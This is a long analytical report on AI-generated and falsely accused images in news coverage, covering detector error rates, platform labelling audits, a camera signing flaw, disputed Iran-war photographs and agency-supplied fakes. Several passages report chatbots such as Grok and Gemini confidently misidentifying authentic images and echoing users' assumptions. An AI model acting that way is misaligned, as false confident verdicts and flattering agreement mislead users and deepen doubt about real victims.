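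Chatbots also identified fake images as real. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, describes a picture, viewed more than a million times, that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. A web developer had made it "for fun" with Google's own image generator, but when people searching for Co asked Google's AI mode about the picture, it wrongly identified it as authentic. Gemini and Copilot made the same mistake with a Gemini-made picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. AFP's fact-checkers reported these cases because the chatbots had failed, so the cases don't provide an error rate. Gemini's newer check for the SynthID watermark should catch some images of this kind if the watermark survives.

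### How often people take real photographs for AI

People make the same two errors when they judge images by eye, which is how many informal AI flags start. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 12,500 people got 62% of about 287,000 judgements right in Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on a deliberately difficult set of portraits and found 54% accuracy, little better than guessing. Both figures combine the two errors, so they do not show how often people mistook real photographs for AI-generated ones.

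Two other studies report the two errors separately. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly recognised authentic photographs 74% of the time, so about a quarter of their judgements of these photographs were false positives. Accuracy ranged from 92% on the easiest photograph to 28% on the hardest. Participants identified some synthetic images almost every time, because an obvious error such as a badly drawn hand can show that a picture is synthetic. Real photographs had no equivalent clue, since hardly anything visible can prove that a picture is real.

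Li and colleagues found a similar error rate among 192 people, who mistook about a fifth of real images for AI-generated ones. The rate was almost the same for everyday scenes as for subjects such as war, disasters and politics, but it was higher for some degraded images. Before any practice, participants wrongly judged that 28% of everyday photographs that had been through social media were AI-generated, compared with 18% of the originals.

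Li and colleagues also asked what participants tended to choose when they could not decide. In the group that saw war, disasters and politics, 89% said "AI-generated", which the researchers called a crisis of trust. But that group judged 79% of the real images and 60% of the synthetic ones to be real, so about 70% of its answers were "real". Participants may have been describing only the few cases in which they were completely stuck, or they may be more suspicious in theory than in practice. Either way, the 89% figure is weak evidence that viewers reject authentic news photographs by default.

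All of these participants also knew that some of the pictures were synthetic and had to look for them. Someone scrolling past a photograph may never wonder whether it is synthetic unless someone raises the question in a reply.

### How many synthetic posts platforms label

Platforms mostly rely on disclosure, metadata and watermarks, so detector tests are weak evidence of how often their labels are wrong or missing. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested the labels directly in October 2025 by posting AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube and checking which were labelled. The platforms labelled 169 of the 516 posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

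Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted 17 files from ten AI tools on four platforms, though YouTube received only the eight videos, and counted the labels that appeared within 24 hours (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

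| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | – | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 posts (61%) in September. Labelling has probably improved, but Instagram's increase may be largely due to the choice of files. Indicator used three companies' tools and found that the result also depended on the device used to upload. Rijsbosch and colleagues used many more tools but at most one image and one video from each.

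Progress has not been steady either. In the March audit, YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a summary by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. In September, YouTube left an OpenAI video unlabelled, and TikTok labelled neither the OpenAI image nor the video.

These were easy cases because the auditors posted the AI tools' files unaltered, and 15 of the 17 files in the September test contained a machine-readable AI signal, which a hoax may well lack.

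Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also looked at posts by other people. In August 2026 they collected 10,722 recent posts by searching for AI terms and for topics such as "flood", "war" and "trump", then examined 500 by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes among the posts from the topic searches, and only 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the sample with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

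With only 43 posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing deepfakes. Even so, if labels depend on signals that hoaxes tend to lack, we would expect a lower rate than the 61% for fresh uploads.

A post can also count as labelled even if few people would notice the label. About 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram appeared only in the post's description, which viewers must tap once or twice to open.

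These audits measure missing labels but not wrong ones, because the auditors uploaded only AI-made files. The closest evidence on platforms' false positives comes from the September study, in which five of the 500 posts carried a platform's AI label although the researchers, after examining each at length, saw no clear sign of AI. The platforms may have detected a signal that the researchers could not see, or they may have labelled authentic posts. Nobody can tell which without the original files. The rate at which major platforms mislabel authentic photographs therefore remains unknown, even though the calculations on misleading labels depend on it.

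### A camera that certified a fake

If detectors and labels are unreliable, a photographer can try to prove that pictures are authentic by using a camera that signs each one as it is taken. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025, a service it described as mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Within weeks, a user known as Horshack demonstrated a flaw that let the camera sign images that were not authentic photographs. Nikon paused the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

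PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the pause kept new users from installing certificates, but some cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. Online checking tools also kept validating images from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. The C2PA software can check for revocation, but a checking service has to use that function.

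A signed fake is a worse kind of false negative than an unlabelled one, because a valid signature is evidence that a camera took the picture. Darapaneni and colleagues assumed in their formula that nobody could forge such signatures. The one flaw Horshack demonstrated was enough to cast doubt on every picture the camera model had signed, though it does not mean that forged signatures are common. Honest photographers lost their certificates too.

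### From test images to real feeds

A detector's error rate on one collection of images poorly predicts its error rate on another. Yu and colleagues ran a detector called Effort with the same threshold on several collections. It wrongly flagged 14% of the real images gathered by Li and colleagues but 98% of those in Synthbuster, a standard test set built from high-quality camera photographs. Another detector, CO-SPY, wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 43% of real images, depending on the collection. To learn how often a detector will flag a newsroom's own photographs, an editor would have to test it on those photographs.

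A test can also make detectors look better than they are. Pandey found that every real image in Chameleon, a widely used collection of pictures from the web, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 synthetic images is. Software could sort the collection almost perfectly by width alone, without learning how AI images look.

Most of these tests use roughly equal numbers of real and synthetic images. Where synthetic images are rarer, a larger share of AI flags are wrong even if the error rates stay the same, as the base-rate formulas show. Rijsbosch and colleagues caution that their figures are not platform-wide rates, because they found the posts through chosen keywords and each platform's recommendations.

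Error rates also count every wrong verdict equally, whether one person sees it or millions do. Hive made no mistakes on NewsGuard's 15 authentic images. But social media users had cited Hive's 96.9% AI score for a genuine video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu as proof that he was dead.

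## Cases of authentic news photographs called AI-generated

The Netanyahu video was one of several authentic news pictures that people called AI-generated in March 2026, during the first weeks of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. The targets of these accusations included Iran's foreign minister, a photographer working for a state-affiliated Iranian outlet, and The New York Times. In each case somebody produced good evidence that the picture was authentic, usually within a few days. There is much less evidence of how many people believed the accusation or kept believing it.

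### An altered photograph from Gaza

These accusations predate the Iran war. In April 2024, a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza circulated. Unknown people used AI to give the man a third leg, then shared the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator based in Israel, traced the altered picture to the original. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that the altered version kept circulating afterwards.

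The altered version was partly AI-made, so a working detector could flag it correctly. The false positive arose when people applied that verdict to the original photograph and to pictures of other victims.

### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. On 2 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Reuters distributed the picture the same day and credited an Iranian government media department and the West Asia News Agency.

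Alimardani and Rigot report that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated, but they mention no evidence that these accounts offered. Other people accepted that it was a photograph but said it was from somewhere else. Shashank Shekhar Jha, an Indian lawyer and influencer who supports the governing party, wrote on 3 March that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His post had more than 600,000 views by the time Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026) examined it. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* reports that X's chatbot, Grok, placed the graves in Jakarta in replies to users, though it sometimes gave a different answer. Gemini placed them in Turkey. The AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery* page lists the two chatbots' errors as a single incident.

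Jha and the chatbots misattributed the photograph rather than calling it AI-generated. A misattribution is easier to disprove. Someone who says a picture comes from Indonesia should be able to produce the older Indonesian picture, and a reverse image search can often show whether one exists. A claim that AI generated the picture requires no such evidence, because a generated image may have no earlier original.

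Alt News found the Reuters copy through a reverse image search. It then compared another picture of the burial site with Google Maps and identified the place as Minab's cemetery. Alt News published its findings on 6 March, four days after the photograph appeared. It was answering Jha, but the location is also evidence against the AI claim, since an image generator would be unlikely to reproduce the layout of one particular cemetery.

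Synthetic pictures of the same event made the accusation more plausible. In *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral*, Malashenko (2026) examined a picture posted on X on 3 March with a caption about 165 coffins. The account that first shared it later disclosed using AI. Full Fact found that a widely shared burial picture did not match the grave photographs released by Iranian state media, and a forensic specialist judged it AI-generated. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that carried Google's SynthID watermark.

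Supporters of the Iranian government had similarly used a synthetic image of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue to cast doubt on a real photograph of the government's victims from that morgue, according to a France 24 article excerpted on a blog by TD (2026). France 24's journalists confirmed the real scene by matching it to several videos, some of them filmed in the same courtyard.

Alimardani and Rigot say the main harm at Minab fell on bereaved families, who had to prove their dead were real. Social media users also accused the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE and other news outlets of publishing a fake photograph of the destroyed school. They relied on Grok's answer that the picture was an old one. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* quotes RTVE's fact-checkers, who found that Grok repeated the error for hours and called the media reports a hoax. None of these accounts estimates how many people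 came to doubt the photographs. The figure of 600,000 views is for Jha's misattribution, and there is no comparable figure for the claim that the graves were AI-generated.

### Niloofar Square and the heatmaps

Erfan Kouchari, working for the state-affiliated Student News Network, photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran on 1 March. The wire service Parspix/ABACA distributed his pictures abroad, where The Telegraph and The Guardian published them.

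An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted the photographs with "heatmaps" laid over them, along with output from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that they were "very likely all AI-generated images". In image forensics, a heatmap uses colour to mark irregularities that may come from editing.

In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) consulted two specialists and found that these heatmaps were probably fabricated. Nikos Sarris, a researcher at the media verification group MeVer, said the colours did not mark any meaningful flaw. He added that detectors usually assess an AI-generated image as a whole, while maps of small areas are more typical of tools for finding older kinds of retouching. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of content, thought AI had generated the heatmaps themselves, and pointed out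 that the legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

On 2 March, Kouchari responded by posting what he called the original and edited versions side by side on Instagram. Both showed a young man, an elderly man and a girl in pyjamas in identical positions, but he had processed the edited version heavily. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds later, from a different position and with different victims in view. His pictures are stronger evidence because they do not depend on Kouchari's own files. Both photographers worked for Parspix/ABACA, so someone who believed that the agency was faking the whole scene could reject both sets, but matching pictures of one place by two photographers are still much harder to fake than a single image.

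The processing may have made the pictures look less natural. According to anlen and Alimardani, such filters can include AI enhancement, although here they did not change what the pictures showed. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) describes how people used AI to enhance photographs of real women in Iranian prisons so aggressively that the pictures looked manufactured, and argues that this made the women's cases harder to defend.

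Kouchari replied in about a day, while anlen and Alimardani published their examination on 17 March, more than two weeks after the strike. When Kouchari posted his comparison, he wrote that "even uploading the raw photos and hundreds of other proofs" would not convince his accusers. The post received 615 likes before he deleted it. There is no report that he lost work or that an outlet withdrew his pictures, so the documented harm is to his reputation and his willingness to keep defending himself.

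### The New York Times and Enghelab Square

On 9 March Arash Khamooshi photographed a huge crowd in Enghelab Square, Tehran, after Iran named Mojtaba Khamenei its new supreme leader. The New York Times published the picture. The same day an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute (ERFI), which described itself as co-founded by a scientist in Australia, called the image "manufactured" and "fabricated". It cited a uniform texture across the crowd, unusually clean areas around the fountain, and flags spaced so evenly that they might have been copied and pasted.

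ERFI supported this with error level analysis, which resaves an image as a JPEG and maps how much each area changes. A pasted-in area may stand out because it has a different compression history. The analysis needs a file as close as possible to the original, but Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*, noticed that ERFI had run at least some of its tests on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons and text around the picture. A screenshot adds its own compression, so the results revealed almost nothing about Khamooshi's photograph.

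ERFI also posted a "normal map", a tool that 3D graphics designers use to simulate how light falls on a surface. On an ordinary photograph, it only turns differences in brightness into coloured patterns. Silverman calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay".

The first post in ERFI's thread drew more than 600,000 views, and several prominent conservatives, including the commentators Mark Levin and Eyal Yakoby, accused the Times of spreading Iranian propaganda. In April, Yakoby posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked Tehran streets and presented it as a picture of the government's massacres of protesters in January.

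The Times replied on 11 March. It named Khamooshi, said he had taken the picture on 9 March, and explained that ERFI had analysed a reposted copy, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*. The next day *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), a guide for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, also described the photograph as authentic. This evidence is less independent than what Alt News had for Minab, because most of it comes from the Times itself. It should satisfy readers who trust the Times to know where its photographer was, but readers who think the paper works for the Iranian government would probably want the original file or someone else's picture of the crowd.

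ERFI later deleted the posts that called the image manufactured or fabricated, but screenshots had already spread on Instagram. CIMPLE Explorer (2026), a database of disputed claims, lists a German version of the accusation dated 13 March, two days after the Times replied. That version alleged that the paper had used an AI photo made by the Iranian regime. By then, anlen and Alimardani judge, many people in Iranian diaspora communities believed the image was AI-generated. The accusation's reach is well documented, but they cite no survey, and no figures for subscriptions, readership or trust in the Times, that would show damage to the paper.

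### The Netanyahu café video

Netanyahu's team released the café video on the weekend of 14–15 March to answer rumours of his death, some of them based on an earlier clip in which he seemed to have six fingers. In the café video, he ordered coffee and showed his hands to the camera. Besides the Hive score, users shared answers from Grok. Its reply to one person, reported by NDTV, was that it was "100 per cent sure" the video was a deepfake.

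The café posted other pictures of his visit. PolitiFact (2026) matched the beams and shelves in the video to footage of the same room from September 2025, and the forensics company GetReal Security found no sign that AI had generated or manipulated the video. These checks appeared by about 17 March. Blachez and colleagues suspect that a filter or light edit blurred the background and caused Hive's error. This is compatible with GetReal's result if the filter did not use AI.

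The video "spectacularly backfired", in the words of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, because the rumours had prepared people to expect a deepfake. No figures show whether more people believed Netanyahu was dead after seeing it than before.

### From flag to lasting doubt

Each accusation appeared within about a day of the picture. The table gives the earliest dated reply in the accounts above, though others may have replied sooner.

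| Picture | First appeared | Accusation | Earliest dated reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab graves | 2 March | Within about a day | Alt News, 6 March |
| Niloofar Square | 1 March | By 2 March | Kouchari, 2 March |
| Enghelab Square | 9 March | 9 March | The New York Times, 11 March |
| Café video | 14–15 March | By 15 March | PolitiFact, about 17 March |

Accusers can act faster than the people who answer them because they need less evidence. ERFI needed a screenshot and free software, and the first people to dismiss the Minab graves apparently needed neither. A convincing reply requires someone to find an original file, a second photographer or a match with a known place. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said of the Netanyahu rumours in the lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) that checking everything is exhausting and that not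 everyone is able to do it.

Chatbots can further spread the claim that a photograph is AI-generated when people ask them to check it. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, and a partner found that some language models adopt the wording and assumptions of a question. A user who asks whether a picture is fake may therefore steer the model towards answering yes. Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh that users should ask only what is visible in a picture, such as its signs or buildings, because asking "Is this real?" leads a chatbot to guess.

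Chatbots are also least reliable in the first hours after an accusation, when people need them most. Silverman and Mantzarlis describe a study of Grok's answers during four misinformation events in 2025, which concluded that Grok became more likely to answer correctly as fact-checks accumulated. Few fact-checks exist in those first hours, so a wrong answer is more likely and can become further "evidence" in the dispute.

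Disproving one claim about an image may not stop people from calling it fake. Hagin told BOOM that when users learned that one of their arguments about the café video was wrong, they moved to the next without reconsidering the rest. Some went from Netanyahu's fingers to the coffee they thought should have spilled, and then to a date on a screen behind the counter. Comparing the image with independent pictures of the same scene is more useful than checking each detail, because accusers can always find another detail, while a match is evidence about the whole image.

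### How often people make false accusations

Nobody seems to have counted how often people call authentic news photographs AI-generated. The nearest figure comes from WITNESS, a human rights organisation whose Deepfakes Rapid Response Force connects journalists and activists with forensic specialists. WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) states that a third of the cases the force receives involve the liar's dividend or plausible deniability.

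The one-third figure covers audio and video as well as photographs, and it comes from a small, selected caseload. WITNESS launched the force in March 2023 and has since handled material from countries including India, Sudan, Ukraine and Venezuela. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that about 40 specialists took part in the pilot, analysing dozens of clips and investigating six high-impact cases in depth. Because people send the force material that is important and hard to settle, the figure suggests that false accusations are a substantial part of difficult disputes, but it cannot show what share of all news photographs are falsely called AI-generated.

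Alimardani and Rigot also write that there were hundreds of instances of the same tactics during Israel's 2023 campaign in Gaza. They do not list the instances or explain the count, which seems to include manipulated propaganda as well as false accusations.

The individual cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because each became known when someone important posted the picture or a large audience saw the accusation. The sample omits accusations that everyone ignored, which makes the typical accusation look more damaging than it is. It also omits accusations so widely believed that nobody investigated them, which makes the typical accusation look less damaging. Much of the documentation comes from people at WITNESS, including anlen and Alimardani, who campaign for better verification tools and provenance metadata. Their campaigning may influence which cases receive attention, but it does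 not make their accounts wrong, and other organisations confirmed the main facts about the Minab and Enghelab Square pictures.

### Is an interval of doubt enough?

Alimardani and Rigot argue that AI-generated lies do not have to survive verification and "only have to create an interval of doubt". In their view, a false accusation circulates while the event is still news and people are forming their first understanding of what happened. By the time the correction arrives, people already doubt the truth, so the person denying the event does not need to win the argument.

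The cases support the claim about timing, since replies took between one and four days, long enough for an accusation to get hundreds of thousands of views. The German post about the Times repeated the accusation after the newspaper had already answered it.

The evidence for damage is much weaker, since a view does not mean that anyone changed their mind. ERFI's 600,000 views include those of people who came to mock the analysis or who already thought the Times was helping the Iranian government. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to measure belief in a photograph before the accusation, after it, and after the correction. Nobody seems to have done this for any of these pictures.

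Existing distrust could instead explain much of the disbelief. During the war of June 2025, Iranian state television aired a supposed photograph of a downed Israeli F-35, and EDMO's *The First AI War* put the likelihood that it was AI-generated at 98%. That same month, many Iranians assumed that their government was exaggerating civilian deaths until they saw the consequences of the strikes for themselves. Alimardani and Rigot attribute this assumption to decades of official lies. Foreign newsrooms also had reasons for caution. *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) describes how agencies had supplied them with synthetic war pictures from SalamPix. The Niloofar Square heatmaps only had to confirm what audiences already suspected, as anlen and Alimardani themselves write.

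If so, the heatmaps may have changed fewer minds than one would expect from how widely they circulated. Suppose a viewer gives a stranger's accusation as much weight as a label from the platform in the first example above, which labels 90% of synthetic images and 5% of authentic photographs. If the viewer was 90% sure a photograph was authentic, their confidence should fall to 33%, a drop of 57 points. If they were only 30% sure, it should fall to about 2%, a drop of 28 points. The second viewer ends up doubting the photograph more, but the accusation caused less of that doubt.

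Distrust of a source can also lead people to mistake real footage for AI-generated footage. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering at an aid site in Rafah run by the US- and Israeli-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation. Many people called it AI-generated, but the forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot regard the footage as real but its message, that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, as propaganda. Viewers had good reasons to reject that message, but they were wrong to call the video AI-generated.

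Doubt about the Minab photograph did not stop others from establishing what had happened there, because there was other evidence. Reuters and several large Indian news outlets used the picture. By the time PolitiFact reviewed Iranian disinformation about the war, preliminary investigations had found that the United States was probably responsible for the strike. Public broadcasters had also located the school using satellite images and eyewitness videos.

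The argument is more convincing where little other evidence exists. During the government's crackdown in January 2026, people in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs of blood pooled on a pavement. The photographs showed only the ground, because raising the phone higher might have attracted attention. Such a picture contains no buildings to match with a map, and a second photographer is unlikely to come forward when guards are searching phones at checkpoints. If someone calls it AI-generated, the doubt may never be resolved.

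## Cases of AI-generated images published as news photographs

In March 2026, while The New York Times and Erfan Kouchari were defending authentic photographs from the Iran war, other news organisations discovered they had published fake ones. Established picture agencies had supplied the fakes as ordinary press photographs.

### From SalamPix to the newsroom

The pictures came from SalamPix, an Iranian agency, which supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press. Abaca Press passed them on to agencies in other countries. Baig and Kietzmann, writing for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), report that the news service RTL Nieuws got them from ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, and that the German magazine Der Spiegel got them from dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. DW had used SalamPix pictures too. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*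 also lists Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and several other German outlets.

One of the fakes was an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier. Another showed yellow cars in a Tehran street with smoke rising behind them, supposedly after a missile strike. A third showed a man in black holding a gun and was captioned as Iranian security forces firing on protesters on 8 January 2026.

Each organisation relied on the one before it, because checking every picture was impractical. Paul Melcher, a former picture-agency executive, explains in the trade publication Kaptur that agencies vet a supplier once and then treat whatever it sends as verified. ANP handles about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, and DW has received an average of 140,000 a day since the start of 2026. Checking each of DW's images for one minute would take about 290 people working eight-hour shifts.

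These volumes are a better excuse for agencies than for publishers, because a newsroom needs to check only the pictures it intends to use, presumably a small fraction of those it receives.

German publishers also have a legal reason to rely on agencies. Under the principle of agency privilege (*Agenturprivileg*), they can publish material from a recognised news agency without verifying it themselves. The principle protects them from liability for false content if they have taken ordinary journalistic care. German courts developed it over about fifty years, and the Federal Constitutional Court has affirmed it, reasoning that publishers could not report fully and promptly if they had to check everything.

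The protection ends when the publisher has concrete reasons to doubt the material or when the agency sends a kill notice, an instruction to clients to stop using a picture and remove it. The publisher must then act quickly. Publishers must take more care with material that could seriously damage someone's reputation, even when it carries an agency's name.

This arrangement lets one bad supplier reach many newsrooms. SalamPix was already an accepted source when the fakes arrived. According to The Decoder, an Iranian photographer admitted passing on pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without saying where they came from. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged SalamPix had done sloppy work.

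At least one of the fakes is hard to explain as state propaganda, though. Human rights organisations say the Revolutionary Guards played a central role in the January crackdown, so the Guards had little reason to circulate a picture of security forces shooting at protesters. Someone may have made that picture because foreign newsrooms wanted images of the protests and few were available.

### How journalists found the fakes

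The Belgian news agency Belga was the first to raise doubts about the SalamPix material. ANP then examined the files' metadata, ran forensic checks and found several signs that pictures were not authentic. It blocked SalamPix and removed about 1,000 pictures from its database. It also warned RTL Nieuws, which had used three of the fakes on its website and in its app. Dpa Picture Alliance, Imago and ddp later blocked SalamPix as well, and several agencies sent kill notices.

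ANP removed the 1,000 pictures because it suspected that some of them were AI-generated. Der Spiegel had Neuramancer, a German forensics company, analyse five suspicious pictures. Neuramancer judged three of them probably AI-generated: the aircraft carrier, an embassy building in Niger, and a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba. The fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the AI image tool Flux 2. The fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls, showed no sign of AI. These five had already attracted suspicion, so the share of fakes in the whole collection was probably well below four in five.

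ANP therefore almost certainly removed authentic photographs too. The removal was a sensible precaution, but few other pictures from Iran were available at the time. The country's internet connectivity fell to 1% of its normal level after the war began, according to anlen and Alimardani.

DW reviewed its own coverage after the first reports. In the Tehran street scene, Baig and Kietzmann found writing that belonged to no language, walls that bulged and vehicles that matched no existing model. The gunman wore two different shoes, and part of his right hand was missing. Such oddities are weak evidence by themselves, but ANP and Neuramancer had already found other fakes from the same supplier, SalamPix, so any other suspicious picture from it was more likely to be synthetic.

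The review also found an older picture that supposedly showed protesters clashing with security forces in the city of Mahabad in November 2022. Several people in it had deformed fingers, a common fault in AI images of that period. Süddeutsche Zeitung found irregularities in older SalamPix pictures as well. If these assessments are right, some fakes had probably been circulating for more than three years.

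anlen and Alimardani suggest that photo agencies could require provenance metadata. An AI-generated aircraft carrier would then have arrived without a camera's signature, which might have prompted someone to look at it more closely. Melcher sees two limits to this remedy. A signature cannot show that the scene was genuine or that the caption is true, and an agency that accepted only signed pictures would have to reject the entire photographic past.

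### What the outlets did next

| Outlet | Supplied by | Response |
|---|---|---|
| RTL Nieuws | ANP | Removed three pictures and explained which ones and why |
| Der Spiegel | dpa Picture Alliance, ddp, Imago | Removed several pictures, reported the forensic results and promised an internal review |
| DW | Picture agencies | Removed all SalamPix pictures and added a correction under each changed article |

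RTL's correction listed the specific pictures that readers should disbelieve. But such a list may also lead readers to assume that the outlet has checked all its other pictures, much as some people in the headline experiments assumed that unstamped headlines had passed a check. DW avoided that problem by removing all SalamPix pictures, including any authentic ones.

When these outlets showed the fakes again to explain what had happened, they labeled them to avoid spreading them further. Der Spiegel added "KI", the German abbreviation for AI, to the credit of the aircraft carrier picture. DW marked the Mahabad picture itself as fake, which is safer because the warning remains if someone copies the image without its caption.

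### The picture of Maduro in handcuffs

A similar failure had occurred two months earlier, after US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro at his home in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Chopra reported for AFP in *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture* that fake and misleading posts about the raid collected millions of views and often drowned out authentic images.

The Berliner Morgenpost, a Funke group newspaper, published an AI-generated image of Maduro in handcuffs that carried the credit "ddp/WD/Polaris". Particle.news' *Photo Agencies Retract AI-Generated Image of Maduro After Forensic Review* reports that ddp confirmed receiving the image from its partner agency Polaris without an AI label.

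AFP's analysts judged the picture inauthentic. The verification tool InVID WeVerify gave an 84% likelihood of AI generation, and Google's Backstory tool also found strong evidence of synthetic manipulation. In the picture, a soldier's hand lacked its little finger, Maduro's shirt was soaked in blood but his undershirt was largely clean, and the scar on his forehead did not match verified photographs. That last comparison is the strongest of these checks.

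Funke's editors removed the picture and published a correction after AFP alerted them. Their apology, summarized by the news aggregator Ground News, explained how the picture had got into print. The agencies ddp and laif withdrew the file. As of 9 January, Polaris had not explained where the picture came from.

The creator of another viral picture of the capture told AFP that he had made it with Google's Gemini, cropped out a watermark and posted it on X, according to Particle.news' *Fact-Checkers Expose AI Fakes of Maduro Capture*. He posted it about 20 minutes after President Trump announced the capture. An agency or newsroom looking for the first picture of a major event could easily come across a fake before any authentic photograph exists.

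Fakes can also reach newsrooms through politicians. In June 2025, Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted a six-second black-and-white video that seemed to show an attack on an Iranian prison. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD featured or referred to it, then deleted the footage and added disclaimers. DW's fact-checkers concluded that the video was most probably AI-generated from an old photograph of the prison gate.

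### How many outlets have made this mistake

Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor at Hochschule Hannover, surveyed 534 people across the image industry in 2026. Kaptur reports that 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier.

The figure covers all AI content, so it may include decorative illustrations as well as fake news photographs. It counts only mistakes that the respondents knew about, so the true share is probably higher. Some of the increase may be due to outlets getting better at noticing their errors.

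Bauernschmitt also found that only two of the twelve German agencies that disclosed their holdings offered any AI images, and that such images made up 0.015% of the twelve agencies' combined catalogue. Melcher cites this as evidence that agencies are the part of the supply chain least affected by AI images. But agencies can declare only the AI images they know about, so they would have counted the SalamPix fakes as photographs before ANP's warning.

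### Responsibility for a fake and for a false accusation

An outlet that has published a fake has misinformed its readers, even if the picture came from a reputable agency. It has to remove the picture, correct the article and explain the mistake. An outlet falsely accused of publishing one doesn't have to do any of this, but must still persuade people that the picture is authentic.

In March 2026, the Canadian broadcaster CBC was wrongly accused of publishing an AI-generated image after it used a photograph of two crying women holding up a picture of Ali Khamenei. A user on X shared an answer from Grok as proof that the photograph was fake, and called it "an all new low, even for CBC". CEDMO's *Canadian broadcaster did not publish AI-generated image after Khamenei's death* explains that Reuters had distributed the photograph and that several other news organisations had used it. Reuters'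 record helped to clear CBC, whereas RTL Nieuws and Der Spiegel could use their agencies' records only to explain how they had been misled.

Agency privilege can protect a German publisher that unknowingly runs an agency's fake, until there is reason for doubt. An accusation that an authentic picture is fake creates no duty to withdraw it, but a detailed accusation could arguably give the publisher enough reason for doubt that it has to investigate at its own expense.

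Readers are not bound by the legal rule and may feel that an outlet is responsible for everything it prints. But under the earlier model of trust, when agencies send a fake to careful and careless outlets alike, printing it is only weak evidence that an outlet is careless, so readers should blame the agencies more.

Some German magazines have reportedly asked picture agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for any fake images they supply. Melcher objects that this would give publishers less reason to check what they print, whereas shared responsibility gives everyone a reason to check. His background is in picture agencies, which would bear the cost. The letters might also make agencies vet their partners more carefully, and the SalamPix and Maduro failures began with partners.

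Abaca also distributed authentic pictures that people called fake, including Kouchari's photographs of Niloofar Square. Someone who had heard about SalamPix might well have become suspicious of anything credited to Abaca. But there is no evidence that the affair caused or strengthened the accusation against Kouchari, who was already answering his accusers on 2 March.

### Whether open correction protects trust

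DW's editor-in-chief, Mathias Stamm, says the broadcaster acknowledges its mistakes and is transparent about them. Melcher argues that correction after publication may be the most realistic safeguard. He sees the SalamPix affair as evidence that the system works, because the agencies that had spread the fakes also exposed and withdrew them.

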